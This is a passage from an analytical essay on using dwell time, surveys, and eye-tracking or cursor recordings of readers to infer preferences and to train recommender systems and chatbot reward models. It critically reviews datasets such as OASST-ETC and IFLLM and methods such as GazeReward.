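| More credible | −2% | +24% |

People spent longer on sensational posts but were more willing to like or share credible ones. Surprise may explain part of the extra time, since surprising posts had longer dwell times and reading experiments show that people take longer to read unexpected words.

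The effects on dwell time are tiny for any one post, about a fifth of a second on a post that someone views for five seconds. They could still change which posts people see when a recommender ranks millions of posts by expected dwell time and shows only the top few.

The study also shows how a developer could validate dwell time as a stand-in for sharing and still be misled. People were more likely to like or share posts they had looked at for longer, with odds about 43 percent higher for each standard deviation of log dwell time. But ranking posts by dwell time would move up sensational posts, which people were less willing to share.

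Clicks do not reliably record considered choices either. Clicks in this experiment had no consequences, and the instruction to decide whether they would share each post probably made people think harder than usual. On real platforms, emotional posts often spread further. Cunningham and colleagues cite an analysis of several studies that found each additional moral-emotional word made a tweet 12 percent more likely to be shared.

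Dwell time also depends on where a post appears. *Yourfeed* (2022), which describes the software behind the imitation feed, reports a pilot study in which 876 people spent the most time on the top post and the least on the bottom one. If a platform puts sensational posts first because people spend longer on them, the higher position will increase that time further.

### Impulse and intention

The split between lingering and sharing suggests that people's behavior may follow several different wants. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) modeled this problem mathematically in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. The platform in their model tries to make its users happy and has no conflicting interest in advertising revenue, but it fails because it assumes that whatever people do is what they want. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of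 potato chips and refills it, when the guest would rather the host took the bowl away.

The model divides a user into an impulsive part and a considered part:

1. Each item in the feed, such as a video, has an average value v to the considered part. Viewing it costs W, the value of whatever the user would otherwise be doing.
2. After each item, the considered part wants to continue with probability q. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it but still cost W.
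3. After each item, the impulsive part goes straight on to the next one with probability p, without considering whether to leave. If it doesn't, the considered part decides.
4. The user visits the platform only if the considered part expects to gain from the whole visit, including the time it will lose to impulse.

For a user who visits, this gives

expected number of items = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

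expected net value = (v − W) / (1 − q) − W × p / (1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the items the user wanted, and the second covers those they viewed after they wanted to stop. The table uses W = 1.

| Feed | p | q | v | Items viewed | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Harder to stop | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Harder still | 0.75 | 0.8 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
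| At the limit | 0.833 | 0.8 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Past the limit | 0.85 | 0.8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.875 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Slower to deliver | 0 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 10 | 3 |

Suppose a platform changes its feed and users go from viewing five items per visit to eight. They may be finding it harder to stop, and their net value has fallen from 5 to 2. Or the feed may stay interesting for longer, and their net value has risen from 5 to 8. Users view eight items either way, so the platform can't tell which has happened. If it keeps making it harder to stop, viewing rises until the user gets nothing out of a visit, and then the user quits. To the platform, its most engaged user would seem to leave without warning.

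In the last row, the user views more items because each one delivers less, not out of impulse. An example is a tutorial spread over ten videos when five would have been enough. This case is probably the most relevant to chatbots, which can pad their answers.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the feed that maximizes viewing is not the best feed for users, it must be harder to stop watching than the best feed, hold people's interest for longer with less valuable items, or both. If nothing on a platform is very compulsive and all of it is about equally valuable, maximizing viewing is close to the best policy. In their model, compulsive content isn't always bad, because a video that is hard to turn off may also be a better video.

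A platform can find out which kind of feed it has by surveying a fairly small number of users. If people say they wanted to view five items but they viewed eight, the unwanted part, p / (1 − p), is 3, so p is 0.75. The platform can also ask how satisfied people were after visits of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with visit length and then falls, the feed is probably valuable but hard to leave.

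The model shows what could go wrong, but not how often real feeds resemble each row. It also assumes that the considered part is always right about what the user wants, and surveys give reason to doubt this.

### When people misreport what they want

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from sources that the rating company NewsGuard considers unreliable. Participants mostly blamed the platforms' algorithms for this. Their stated preferences are difficult to interpret because telling a researcher that you want accurate news is easy and makes a good impression.

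The study can't show how common the gap is, because the team deliberately interviewed only people who had it, 20 in all. To make participants less likely to present themselves in a flattering way, the researchers had them build a news feed for an invented person. Participants considered these feeds more satisfying than one designed for engagement. This evidence is limited because they were judging their own work, and because people may choose worthier news for someone else than they would read themselves.

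Behavior can also reveal wants that people don't report. Zhao and colleagues quote two Netflix engineers who argued that ranking films by predicted rating can exclude films that a member would like to watch but might not rate highly. Someone might give a documentary about a famine five stars and still prefer a three-star comedy after work. The rating may reflect how good they think the film is, while the choice reflects what they want that evening, so choosing the comedy isn't necessarily a failure of self-control.

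Survey answers also depend heavily on the question. Cunningham and colleagues based their paper on a workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms. Several participants had seen large differences between the answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" Some said that people rarely give anything but a 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose the "good for the world" question because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. If so, the survey was not independent evidence for those measures.

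Surveys also get few answers. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, report that Kuaishou shows a satisfaction question on about 0.5 percent of video views and that people click on fewer than 2 percent of the questions, which is less than one answer per 10,000 views. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) describes a similar problem with a news recommender. Many readers of its newsletters only skim the headlines, so their clicks don't show whether they are satisfied, and very few people answered the weekly surveys meant to find out.

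Kuaishou's answers also come from a selected group. The question appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the middle of the video, so people who leave almost immediately never see it. Among those who answered, satisfied viewers showed more positive behavior than their own average, and dissatisfied viewers showed less. This supports the view that behavior contains information about satisfaction, at least on average.

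### Quality ratings and slow effects

Most large platforms still rank mainly by predicted engagement, and it works for their purposes. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, those users spent 20 percent less time on Facebook and 10 percent less on Instagram over three months. Dwell time also seems to be a better target than clicks. YouTube ranked videos to get as many clicks as possible until 2012, when it began to count watch time as well. The company reported fewer clicks at first but more people returning in the long run. Cunningham and colleagues collected these results from published papers, company statements and leaked documents.

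Many platforms also use quality ratings, which score an item the same way no matter who is viewing it. Some scores come from paid raters, and others come from models trained on such ratings. Using them usually reduces engagement at first, but two experiments suggest this effect can reverse.

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in a comparison group after three months |
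| Facebook removed several quality ratings for some users | Posts viewed up about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity lower after two years |

Platforms typically test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. In both cases, a test that short would probably have favored the version that people ended up using less.

Satisfaction is different from long-term use and much harder to change or measure. In 2018, Facebook changed its ranking to favor "meaningful social interactions". The number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5 percent, and a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being. One internal document described such measures as often too noisy to guide everyday product decisions. If Facebook has trouble detecting these effects, it isn't surprising that the MovieLens experiment found none.

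### Predicting what people would say

Surveys are more useful when a platform can also predict people's answers about items it didn't ask about. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual items, and many train models to predict the answers from behavior and other data. The predictions are rough; one platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 with people's real answers, which accounts for 4 percent of the variation.

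Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports better results. Facebook asked randomly chosen viewers how well a short video matched their interests. When its earlier rules for guessing people's interests indicated a match, viewers agreed only 48.3 percent of the time.

Meta then trained a model on the survey answers, using its existing predictions of engagement as inputs. When the model predicted that a video matched a viewer's interests, the viewer agreed 63.2 percent of the time. The model found 66.1 percent of all the videos that matched people's interests, up from 45.4 percent. In a test with more than 10 million users, adding the model to the ranking produced 5.4 percent more high survey ratings, 6.84 percent fewer low ones and 5.2 percent more engagement.

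So satisfaction and engagement don't always conflict. The result also supports using behavior as an input, because the engagement predictions became more useful once Meta used survey answers to decide how to combine them. However, Meta judged success partly by the same question it had trained the model on. A different question, such as whether people were glad they had spent the time, would be a stronger test.

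In a second Meta project, *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked viewers how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. They collected 63,708 answers and tested whether these helped predict who would come back the next day. Other groups of viewers answered one of two questions that are more common.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy |
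|---|---|
| Behavior and background data only | 78.0% |
| Plus "Was this video worth your time?" | 78.0% |
| Plus "To what extent does this video match your interests?" | 78.2% |
| Plus likelihood of returning | 83.0% |

When Bakhshi and colleagues used predicted answers to the new question in ranking, visits per user rose by 0.03 percent over 14 days, and clicks on "not interested" fell by about 2.6 percent. They conclude that asking people about their intentions is more informative than asking what they thought of a video.

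That is true if the aim is to predict return visits. But the table also suggests that whether someone returns the next day has little to do with whether they thought a video was worth their time, at least once a platform has data on their past behavior. A person who scrolls every night and regrets it could honestly answer that they are "very likely" to return.

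## Studies that record people reading chatbot answers

Since 2025, several teams have recorded the eye or cursor movements of people who read chatbot answers and said which ones they preferred. These studies measure preference, unlike most reading experiments, and they use the kind of text that a chatbot developer wants to improve, unlike the studies of search results and video feeds. Their results seem to conflict. People spent less time on the better answers in one dataset and more in another, and in a third the result depended on the measure. Most of the conflict comes from mixing up time per word with time per answer, and the readers' own preferences with other people's. Once these are separated, the studies show a modest signal of preference, mostly when people had two answers on the screen together.

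### Four recordings of nearly the same task

Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, recorded the eye movements of 24 people reading chatbot answers. The study used 360 questions from a public collection of chatbot conversations, each with the two answers that earlier volunteers had ranked furthest apart. Readers saw one answer at a time and rated it, then chose between the two. They could skip questions they knew too little about.

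He and colleagues call their dataset GREAT. Their 38 readers were students on English-language degree courses who were not native English speakers. Each read 15 pairs drawn from only 39 short texts, which came from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that other people had already compared.

The study by Chang and colleagues came closest to ordinary chatbot use. The 59 online workers in their dataset, IFLLM, each chose a topic, asked at least three questions about it and read answers from well-known chatbots. In 695 comparisons, two answers appeared side by side in scrollable boxes. The workers had to rate the answers before they could ask the next question.

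*Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) presents a fourth dataset, PreferRead. The team blurred all the text except where the cursor was, so people had to point at what they were reading, which they rarely do on a normal web page. The team chose this method over webcam eye tracking.

| | OASST-ETC | GREAT | IFLLM | PreferRead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 24 | 38 | 59 | 300 |
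| Comparisons | 326 pairs of answers | 487 (from 39 texts) | 695 | 1,000 pairs, three readers each |
| Instrument | Eye tracker, 60 samples a second | Eye tracker, 60 samples a second | Webcam and cursor, about 10 samples a second | Cursor on blurred text |
| Average answer | 58 words | 65 words | Often long enough to scroll | About 136 words |
| Answers on screen while reading | One | One | Two | Two |

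### Time per word and time per answer

The table below shows how the better answer in a pair differed from the other. "Better" is based on the label each team used in its analysis.

| Dataset | Measure | Better answer |
|---|---|---|
| OASST-ETC | Total reading time per word | Less |
| OASST-ETC | Number of fixations per word | Fewer |
| OASST-ETC | First fixation on a word | Shorter |
| GREAT | Gaze time per pixel | More |
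| GREAT | Fixation time on the whole text | Less |
| GREAT | Regressions in the whole text | More |
| IFLLM | Reading time on the whole answer | More |
| IFLLM | Furthest point reached in the answer | Further |

OASST-ETC and IFLLM could both be right about the same reader, even though their results seem opposite. Suppose someone reads a preferred answer of 200 words at 0.25 seconds a word and a rejected answer of 100 words at 0.35 seconds a word. The preferred answer takes 50 seconds and the rejected one 35, so the reader spends more total time on the preferred answer, as in IFLLM, but less time per word, as in OASST-ETC.

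The preferred answers in OASST-ETC were longer. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues give an effect size of 3.37 for the difference in word count. This isn't comparable to the effect of 0.20 for reading time per word, which is based on single pairs of answers, because the word-count figure is based on the averages of 24 readers, and averaging removes most of the variation between answers. If the differences between pairs follow a normal curve, an effect of 0.20 means that the rejected answer took more time per word in about 58 percent of pairs.

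People also tend to read long answers less thoroughly, which lowers the average time per word. De Langis and colleagues found that their readers disproportionately skipped the later parts of answers. In IFLLM, people reached the end of short answers quickly and went back over them, but spent most of their time on long answers in the early part. So if preferred answers are longer, they will tend to get less time per word even when preference has no effect on how anyone reads. (Word length can't explain the result. The preferred answers had slightly longer words, which normally take more time.)

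GREAT is harder to reconcile with the other studies because its better texts got more time per pixel but less time overall. He and colleagues define gaze time per pixel only as the average eye-movement time for each pixel, but it seems to be reading time divided by the length of the printed lines. The average text took 21.4 seconds, at 1.9 milliseconds per pixel, which gives about 11,200 pixels, or 173 for each of its 65 words. That is roughly the width of a word in the large type the team used, so the measure is probably close to reading time per word.

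If so, time per pixel can rise while total time falls only if the better texts were shorter. For example, 60 words at 0.36 seconds each take 21.6 seconds, and 75 words at 0.32 seconds each take 24. Readers spending less time per word on longer texts would then explain the results in both datasets. Better answers got less time per word in OASST-ETC, where they were longer, and more in GREAT, where they were probably shorter.

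This explanation rests on a guess about how the team calculated the measure, and it doesn't explain the regressions. A shorter text should produce fewer of them in total, but better texts in GREAT produced more. The regression count is also doubtful. On average, the software recorded 109 eye movements per text and classified 48 of them (44 percent) as backward, while the usual figure in reading is 5 to 20 percent. People reading in a foreign language and comparing texts may well go back more often than usual. But an eye tracker that takes 60 samples a second takes only about two during a typical jump of the eyes, so some of these regressions may be noise.

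### A prediction that could not fail

He and colleagues predicted that people would spend less gaze time per pixel on better texts, because good writing reads smoothly. They found that gaze time per pixel clearly rose with text quality, and wrote that this supported the prediction because longer gaze reveals "increased cognitive engagement". They also predicted that better texts would produce more regressions, a sign of deeper processing, and less total fixation time, a sign of less effort.

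Each of these explanations is believable by itself, but together they allow both more effort and less effort to count as evidence of quality. The results can still be useful for prediction, since a measure can work without anyone knowing why, but they don't support any particular account of what the reader was thinking.

### Whose preference the labels record

OASST-ETC and GREAT both collected the readers' own judgments, but their main analyses use the labels that came with the texts. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues kept the original labels because developers would train on them and because this makes the results easier to reproduce. In an appendix, they report that the readers' own choices matched the labels in only 58 percent of trials, where chance would give 50 percent. Agreement ranged from 42 to 70 percent across eight groups of readers. The answers labeled "rejected" in the paper had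 therefore been rejected by other people, and the reader often preferred them.

This makes it hard to read the result as a sign of the readers' preferences. If a person's eye movements depended only on which answer that person preferred, labels that are right 58 percent of the time and wrong 42 percent of the time would shrink the measured difference to 16 percent of the true one. To produce the observed effect of 0.20, the true effect would have to be about 1.25, which means that nearly nine times out of ten, people would spend more time per word on the answer they disliked. No study in this field has found an effect close to that size.

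These differences are more likely to come from the wording of the answers. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues ran the same answers through a model that predicts eye movements from text alone. The model was trained on other people's reading of ordinary sentences, so its predictions can't reflect the opinions of anyone in the study. It still predicted longer first fixations for the rejected answers (an effect of 0.22, compared with 0.18 for the real readers) and more reading time per word (0.12, compared with 0.20).

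For the 107 pairs on which all three readers of an answer agreed, however, the difference in real reading time per word was slightly larger, at 0.26, while the model's predictions no longer differed significantly. Real readers may therefore have been responding to something the model did not account for. The team also recorded skin conductance, which averaged 3.06 microsiemens for chosen answers and 3.05 for rejected ones.

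The labels in GREAT are closer to what its readers thought. The readers' own scores agreed with the MT-Bench labels 80 percent of the time, after the team converted both to the same three-point scale. IFLLM and PreferRead avoid any mismatch between label and reader by using each person's own choice as the label.

The simplest way to settle the disagreement would be to reanalyze OASST-ETC and GREAT with the readers' own choices as labels, and compare answers of about the same length. Both teams have published their data.

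### Going back to the answer already chosen

Even when the label is the reader's own choice, a link between looking at an answer and preferring it doesn't show which came first. In PreferRead, people returned to something they had already read in 54 percent of trials, counting only visits of at least a second. They reread the answer they chose in 38.4 percent of cases and the one they rejected in 25.4 percent. Among people who reread anything, 74 percent returned last to the answer they chose.

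De Langis and colleagues interpret this last visit as a final check before submitting. That seems right, and the visit resembles the last-second shift of gaze toward the chosen picture in the experiment with AI-generated images. In both cases, the extra attention occurs largely because the person has almost decided, so someone who reads one answer and never has to choose may not make such a visit.

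Rereading is also weak evidence about a single answer. Given the rates of 38.4 and 25.4 percent, a return visit multiplies the odds that an answer is the chosen one by about 1.5. People also differ a lot in how often they reread, though few did so in all ten of their trials or in none. The team expected people to reread more when the two answers were similar in meaning, but found no such relation.

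The PreferRead data may be more useful for judging how far to trust a choice. People who reread tended to agree more with the other two readers of the same pair, while long reading times and long paths between the question and the answers were associated with less agreement. A reader who goes back once to check may be careful, but one who goes back and forth several times is probably unsure. Software that adds up all returns would combine these two behaviors.

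IFLLM has the same problem with timing. People typed questions, read answers and rated them in one session, with the rating questions directly below the answers. Chang and colleagues tried to remove this effect from some measures by leaving out periods when they estimated the person was rating or typing. Other measures cover the whole session, and even the cleaned ones include any time people spent on an answer after deciding on a rating but before clicking.

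This objection applies less to the finding that people read further into answers they prefer, because stopping halfway is a plausible reaction to a bad answer. How far someone reads also depends on how long the answer is, but length doesn't seem to explain much of the preference in IFLLM. Reward models given the full text, which could therefore take length into account, predicted people's preferences only slightly better than chance. Reading a little further also mattered less once someone had already read a lot.

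### Predicting the choice

GREAT directly compares eye movements with the surprisal that a language model assigned to each text, which a developer can calculate without any readers. The table shows how much of the variation in the MT-Bench labels each measure explained.

| Information | Explained in the full data | Explained in held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| Three eye measures | 9.9% | 8.2% |
| Surprisal | 6.2% | 9.2% |
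| Both | 11.9% | 12.5% |

On held-out data, surprisal alone did slightly better than the eye measures, and combining the two improved on surprisal alone by 3.3 percentage points. The team interprets the positive effect of surprisal as a sign that people favor novel or informative text. However, their formula sums surprisal over all words instead of averaging it, so a long text of predictable words can score higher than a short text of surprising ones. The result therefore doesn't show whether people liked less predictable wording.

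All the figures from GREAT also depend on only 39 texts, and the relations might look quite different with another 39. The analysis uses roughly 970 readings and allows for differences between readers and between the chatbots that wrote the texts, but not for many people reading the same text. If three or four texts happened to be both good and awkward to read, each reading of them would count as separate evidence that good texts take longer. A random split into training and test data has a similar weakness, since most texts will appear in both sets.

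He and colleagues also built a small reward model to predict their readers' own preferences. For the 30 percent of comparisons where readers had a strong preference, the text-based version was right 60.1 percent of the time and the best version with eye measures was right 63.9 percent of the time, a difference of five or six comparisons out of roughly 146. When the team trained and tested on all comparisons, including weak preferences and ties, the text-based version was right 50.5 percent of the time and the best version with eye measures 51.7 percent.

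Chang and colleagues report a larger gain, from 55 to 64 percent. They trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, on features such as how long the cursor and gaze stayed on each answer and how far they went.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, judging the text without further training | 53.0% |
| Reward model using text only | 55.5% |
| Same model, with selected gaze and cursor features added as text | 59.0% |
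| Random forest with all features | 60.7% |
| Random forest with selected features, leaving out the cursor | 60.9% |
| Random forest with selected features, leaving out gaze | 62.7% |
| Random forest with all selected features | 64.2% |

The 64 percent figure is too high an estimate of accuracy on new comparisons. The team started with more than 100 features and chose the 50 that mattered most by training a random forest on all 695 comparisons. It then split the comparisons into five parts and tested a model on each part after training it on the other four, so the test comparisons had already helped decide which features the model used. With so many features and so few comparisons, some features will seem predictive by chance, and this procedure selects them. The random forest that used all the features avoids this problem, and it scored 60.7 percent.

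Part of the remaining five points may come from using a random forest. The paper doesn't report the accuracy of a random forest that used only the text features, such as the lengths of the question and the answers. Adding the recordings to the text-based reward model, without changing the type of model, raised its accuracy by 3.5 points, though this test also used the selected features. The recordings therefore probably contain some information about preference, but less than a reader would infer from the headline figure.

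The cursor helped more than gaze did, which isn't surprising given that WebGazer's typical error spans about two words. The cursor was also unusually informative in IFLLM because the instructions encouraged workers to move the mouse to where they were looking, and they had to put it over an answer's box to scroll. When answers were short, the cursor followed gaze only weakly, and the random forest relied more on gaze. Cursor data would be less useful from a site that gives no such instruction and lets users scroll the whole page with the cursor anywhere.

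The team also removed workers who, according to the recordings, spent little time looking at the answers and who wrote weak summaries of them. This is sensible quality control for paid work, but it excludes some people who barely read, and a real service would have such users.

Most chatbots show one answer at a time, and in that setting the recordings were weak predictors of what people thought of an answer. When Chang and colleagues tried to predict a person's rating of a single answer from 1 to 5, their model explained about 5 percent of the variation. They point out that people use rating scales differently and that workers rarely changed their rating within a session, which left little variation to predict. The team therefore also asked whether each answer was better than the previous one. A random forest, again with selected features, predicted this with 62.9 percent accuracy on a balanced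 set of 248 cases. They balanced the set because people preferred the newer answer 70 percent of the time.

### Training on the predictions

Chang and colleagues then used the predicted preferences to train language models, which few other studies of recorded reading have done:

1. They took eight small language models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, and fine-tuned them to imitate the chatbot answers in the dataset.
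2. Their reward model predicted which answer in each pair the worker had preferred. They used only predictions for pairs that were not among the ones it had just trained on.
3. They trained each language model on these predicted preferences with DPO.
4. The models answered 300 questions, once with the fine-tuning alone and once with DPO added. GPT-4.1 mini, an AI model from OpenAI, compared the two answers and scored each from 1 to 10.

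The table shows how much DPO raised the average score. Each gain has a standard error of about 0.05.

| Source of the preferences | Gain over fine-tuning | DPO answer won | Fine-tuned answer won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor features | 0.35 | 53.5% | 42.0% |
| Text and selected gaze and cursor features, text-based model | 0.20 | 50.7% | 45.0% |
| Cursor and gaze features | 0.19 | 50.1% | 45.9% |
| Text only | 0.12 | 49.4% | 45.5% |
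| Gaze features | 0.11 | 48.7% | 46.7% |
| Workers' explicit choices | 0.11 | 49.5% | 46.3% |

Training on cursor features raised the average score from about 4.8 to 5.2. The gain was small, but all eight models improved, compared with six of the eight when they were trained on the workers' explicit choices. Their answers also got shorter with cursor features (an average length of 203, down from 229), so the models didn't raise their scores by padding. Shorter answers can't explain the gain either, because the models trained on gaze features wrote answers of about the same length and gained only 0.11.

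This comparison doesn't establish that guesses about people's preferences, right less than two-thirds of the time, are better for training than the preferences themselves, which would be a remarkable result. The models in the last row of the table differed from the others in both their labels and their training method. A reward model gives a probability for each guess, and the team trained on the guesses with a variant of DPO that emphasizes the pairs where the reward model is confident. A click has no such probability, so the team trained on the explicit choices with ordinary DPO.

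Chang and colleagues conclude that confidence matters a lot, and this may be the main lesson of their study. But they didn't try keeping the explicit choices and using the cursor data only to weight them. They also didn't train on the cursor-based guesses with ordinary DPO, which would have shown how much of the gain comes from the training method.

Another reason for caution is that greater accuracy didn't always bring larger training gains. Adding gaze to the cursor features raised the reward model's accuracy from 62.7 to 64.2 percent but cut the gain almost in half. The workers' own choices, which are by definition a perfectly accurate record of what they chose, produced one of the smallest gains. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model with gaze data fitted noise. The cursor features may also have favored some quality that GPT-4.1 mini rates highly but that these workers didn't especially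 care about.

The gain from cursor features grew with the length of the answers, from 0.22 for short ones to 0.43 for long ones. This fits the idea that scrolling makes cursor data informative. It also suggests the method would help least with short factual answers that fit on one screen.

### The AI judge and the human check

All of those gains depend on the AI judge, so the team paid online workers to check it. The check covered 30 questions and one language model, Llama 3.2 3B, with two workers judging each answer. Workers had to look up one factual claim from every answer, which made their judgments more careful.

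The check tested the version trained on cursor and gaze together and the version trained on text-based predictions. It didn't include the model trained on cursor features alone, which had the gain of 0.35. Workers rated the cursor-and-gaze version higher overall than the fine-tuned model in 37 percent of judgments and lower in 15 percent. For the text-based version, the figures were 25 and 32 percent. Workers found the cursor-and-gaze version more relevant. They also rated it slightly more factual and slightly less informative, but neither difference was statistically significant.

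This is encouraging evidence for using the recordings, but it rests on only about 60 judgments per version. The paper also gives two different figures for one of its main results, the average change in overall rating for the text-based version, which is −0.41 in one table and −0.05 in another. The −0.41 also appears as the result for a different question, which asked workers to compare the two answers directly, so one of the tables probably contains a copying error. If −0.05 is correct, text-based training made almost no difference to the overall rating.

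Chang and colleagues consider the AI judge validated because it agreed with individual workers about as well as the workers agreed with each other. The correlations were 0.50 and 0.36 between the judge and a worker, and 0.25 and 0.35 between two workers. All four are low, which mainly shows that people disagree about which answer is better. The judge and the workers also ranked the two versions of Llama 3.2 3B differently. Across all 300 questions, the judge found a gain of 0.54 from text-based training and 0.38 from cursor and gaze, while the workers preferred the cursor-and-gaze version. Cursor features alone, the best source on average, produced a gain of only 0.26 for this model.

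The existing human check of the cursor-only models cost $270 in total, so a larger one would still be cheap compared with the training. Collecting the recordings is harder to scale, because a reward model that depends on cursor or gaze data can't score an answer until somebody has read it, while a text-based reward model can score a new answer in a fraction of a second. Each time the language model changes, the developer has to record people reading its new answers.

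## Training language models on predicted gaze and product logs

Developers can avoid recording readers' eyes or cursors for every new answer by having software predict where people would look, or by using what their products already log, such as whether someone copied an answer. Predicted gaze has improved some small reward models, but the published comparisons don't show that gaze itself caused the improvement. Logs do contain information about real users, and companies already train on them, mostly on deliberate acts such as accepting a line of code. The main danger of training on logs is that a model can learn to get users to do these things without helping them.

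### Adding predicted gaze to a reward model

Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Eye to AI*, introduced the best-known method, GazeReward. It works in four steps:

1. A gaze predictor, which is a small model trained on eye-tracking recordings, receives a question and an answer. For each token (a word or piece of a word), it predicts measures such as total reading time.
2. A small network converts each prediction into a vector of the size that the reward model uses to represent a token.
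3. The software either places these vectors in front of the text or adds each one to the vector of its own token.
4. The reward model then learns from people's choices in the usual way, while the gaze predictor stays fixed.

The team used two predictors, one trained on recordings of about 70 people and the other on recordings of about 110, all reading ordinary texts rather than chatbot answers. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each reward model picked the answer that people had preferred. OASST1 is the collection from which OASST-ETC later took its texts, and HelpSteer2 is a set of answers that annotators rated for helpfulness.

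| Reward model built on | OASST1, text only | OASST1, best with gaze | HelpSteer2, text only | HelpSteer2, best with gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 65.5 | 71.5 | 53.3 | 62.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.9 | 70.2 | 54.7 | 62.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 66.3 | 71.0 | 54.1 | 58.7 |

The test sets are small. OASST1's has 416 pairs, so the gain from 65.5 to 71.5 percent is about 25 pairs. That gain is not marked as statistically significant, probably because the three text-only training runs varied so much (a standard deviation of 2.1 points). The 9.1-point gain on HelpSteer2, about 33 of 364 pairs, is significant.

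Each "best" figure is the best result from several versions, which inflates it. That selection can't explain why all 30 versions with gaze beat the text-only model they were compared with. But the 30 comparisons share only six text-only models, so the gaze versions could have done better because those six were weak.

The text-only models seem to have been weak. On HelpSteer2 they barely beat guessing. On RewardBench, a standard test where guessing scores 50 percent, the text-only models trained on OASST1 scored 46.9, 50.9 and 41.2 percent. The paper reports a gain of more than 40 percent for Mistral, which is a relative gain from 41.2 to 60.5 percent. Text-only reward models of similar size, trained on far more comparisons, were already scoring above 80 percent. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues did tune the text-only models, and they attribute the low scores to small models and small datasets.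 So gaze features may help when training data is scarce, but a developer with plenty of comparisons has less reason to use them.

### What predicted gaze can and can't add

There is an obvious objection to all this. The predictor computes gaze from the text, and the reward model already has the text. If x is the question and answer, and g is the gaze predicted from them, then

P(a person prefers the answer | x, g) = P(a person prefers the answer | x)

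Predicted gaze for an answer is the same whether the reader loved the answer, hated it or never opened it. It isn't an implicit signal, because nobody was using the system when it was produced. A recording of a real reader's gaze can show that the reader skipped the second half.

Predicted gaze can still help, because the equation describes an ideal model that has learned everything x can reveal, and a real model trained on 6,567 pairs has not. Suppose a child has to work out what carpets cost from their length and width. Telling the child each carpet's area adds no information, but it saves the child from having to discover multiplication. Similarly, a gaze predictor has learned from real readers which words slow people down, and this could be a useful starting point for judging prose. In OASST-ETC, predicted gaze differed slightly between chosen and rejected answers, so a reward model has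 some signal to learn from.

Other explanations for the gain have nothing to do with gaze:

- Extra capacity. The network in step 2 has only 0.53 million parameters, next to 8 billion in the reward model, so it can't store much. Placing gaze vectors in front of the text also makes the input much longer, which gives the model more room to compute. But adding the vectors to the text doesn't lengthen the input, and that version improved too.
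- Noise. Disturbing the input a little can stop a model from memorizing a small training set.
- Length and word frequency. Long, rare words take longer to read, so predicted gaze partly repeats these simple facts in a form that is easy to use.

A developer could test these explanations by giving each answer the gaze features of a different answer, or random numbers. If accuracy still rose, gaze could not be the reason. Replacing predicted reading time with word length and frequency would test the last explanation. The GazeReward paper contains none of these tests. They matter because when Kaufmann's team trained reward models on real annotation times, those times did no better than a random order.

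*Probing for Reading Times* (2026) uses this kind of control on a related problem. It predicts people's reading times from a language model's internal layers, and repeats the analysis after randomly shuffling the reading times used for training. This approach is also relevant to the objection, because the better a language model's own layers predict reading times, the less a separate gaze predictor can add to a reward model built on that model.

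### Spreading gaze over neighboring words

*Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) changes how GazeReward uses predicted gaze. Readers also see text around the word they are looking at, mostly to its right in English, so the method spreads each token's predicted reading time over its neighbors. The weights follow a bell curve whose width on each side is learned during training. The table gives accuracy on OASST1 for Llama 3 8B, averaged over six runs.

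| How the predicted time is spread | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Not at all (GazeReward) | 69.2% |
| Evenly, over one token to the left and four to the right | 70.2% |
| Bell curve with a fixed width, wider on the right | 71.5% |
| Bell curve with a learned width, the same on both sides | 74.2% |
| Bell curve with a learned width for each side | 74.8% |

Accuracy also rose on HelpSteer2, from 59.5 to 62.6 percent, and on a third dataset, UltraFeedback, from 65.7 to 74.2.

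Lee and colleagues point out that the learned curve usually extends further to the right, as human vision does in reading. This asymmetry is weak evidence that the model has learned something about human attention, because a symmetrical curve did almost as well and the curve for HelpSteer2 extended further to the left.

The improvement casts some doubt on the idea that gaze shows which words matter. With the average widths from the last row, a token in the middle of a text keeps only about 19 percent of its own predicted reading time, and with the symmetrical curve about 12 percent. Accuracy therefore rose when the software smoothed out most of the detail about individual words. Lee and colleagues suggest that spreading reduces the effect of errors in the predictions, which is plausible. But after that much smoothing, the predictions may reflect little more than how dense each stretch of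 text is.

The comparison was with GazeReward, not a text-only model, so we can't tell from it whether predicted gaze helps. The results also varied widely between runs. Without spreading, the six runs had a standard deviation of 4.9 points, so the average of three runs could easily be off by three points. The GazeReward paper reported a standard deviation of only 0.6 for three runs of nearly the same setup.

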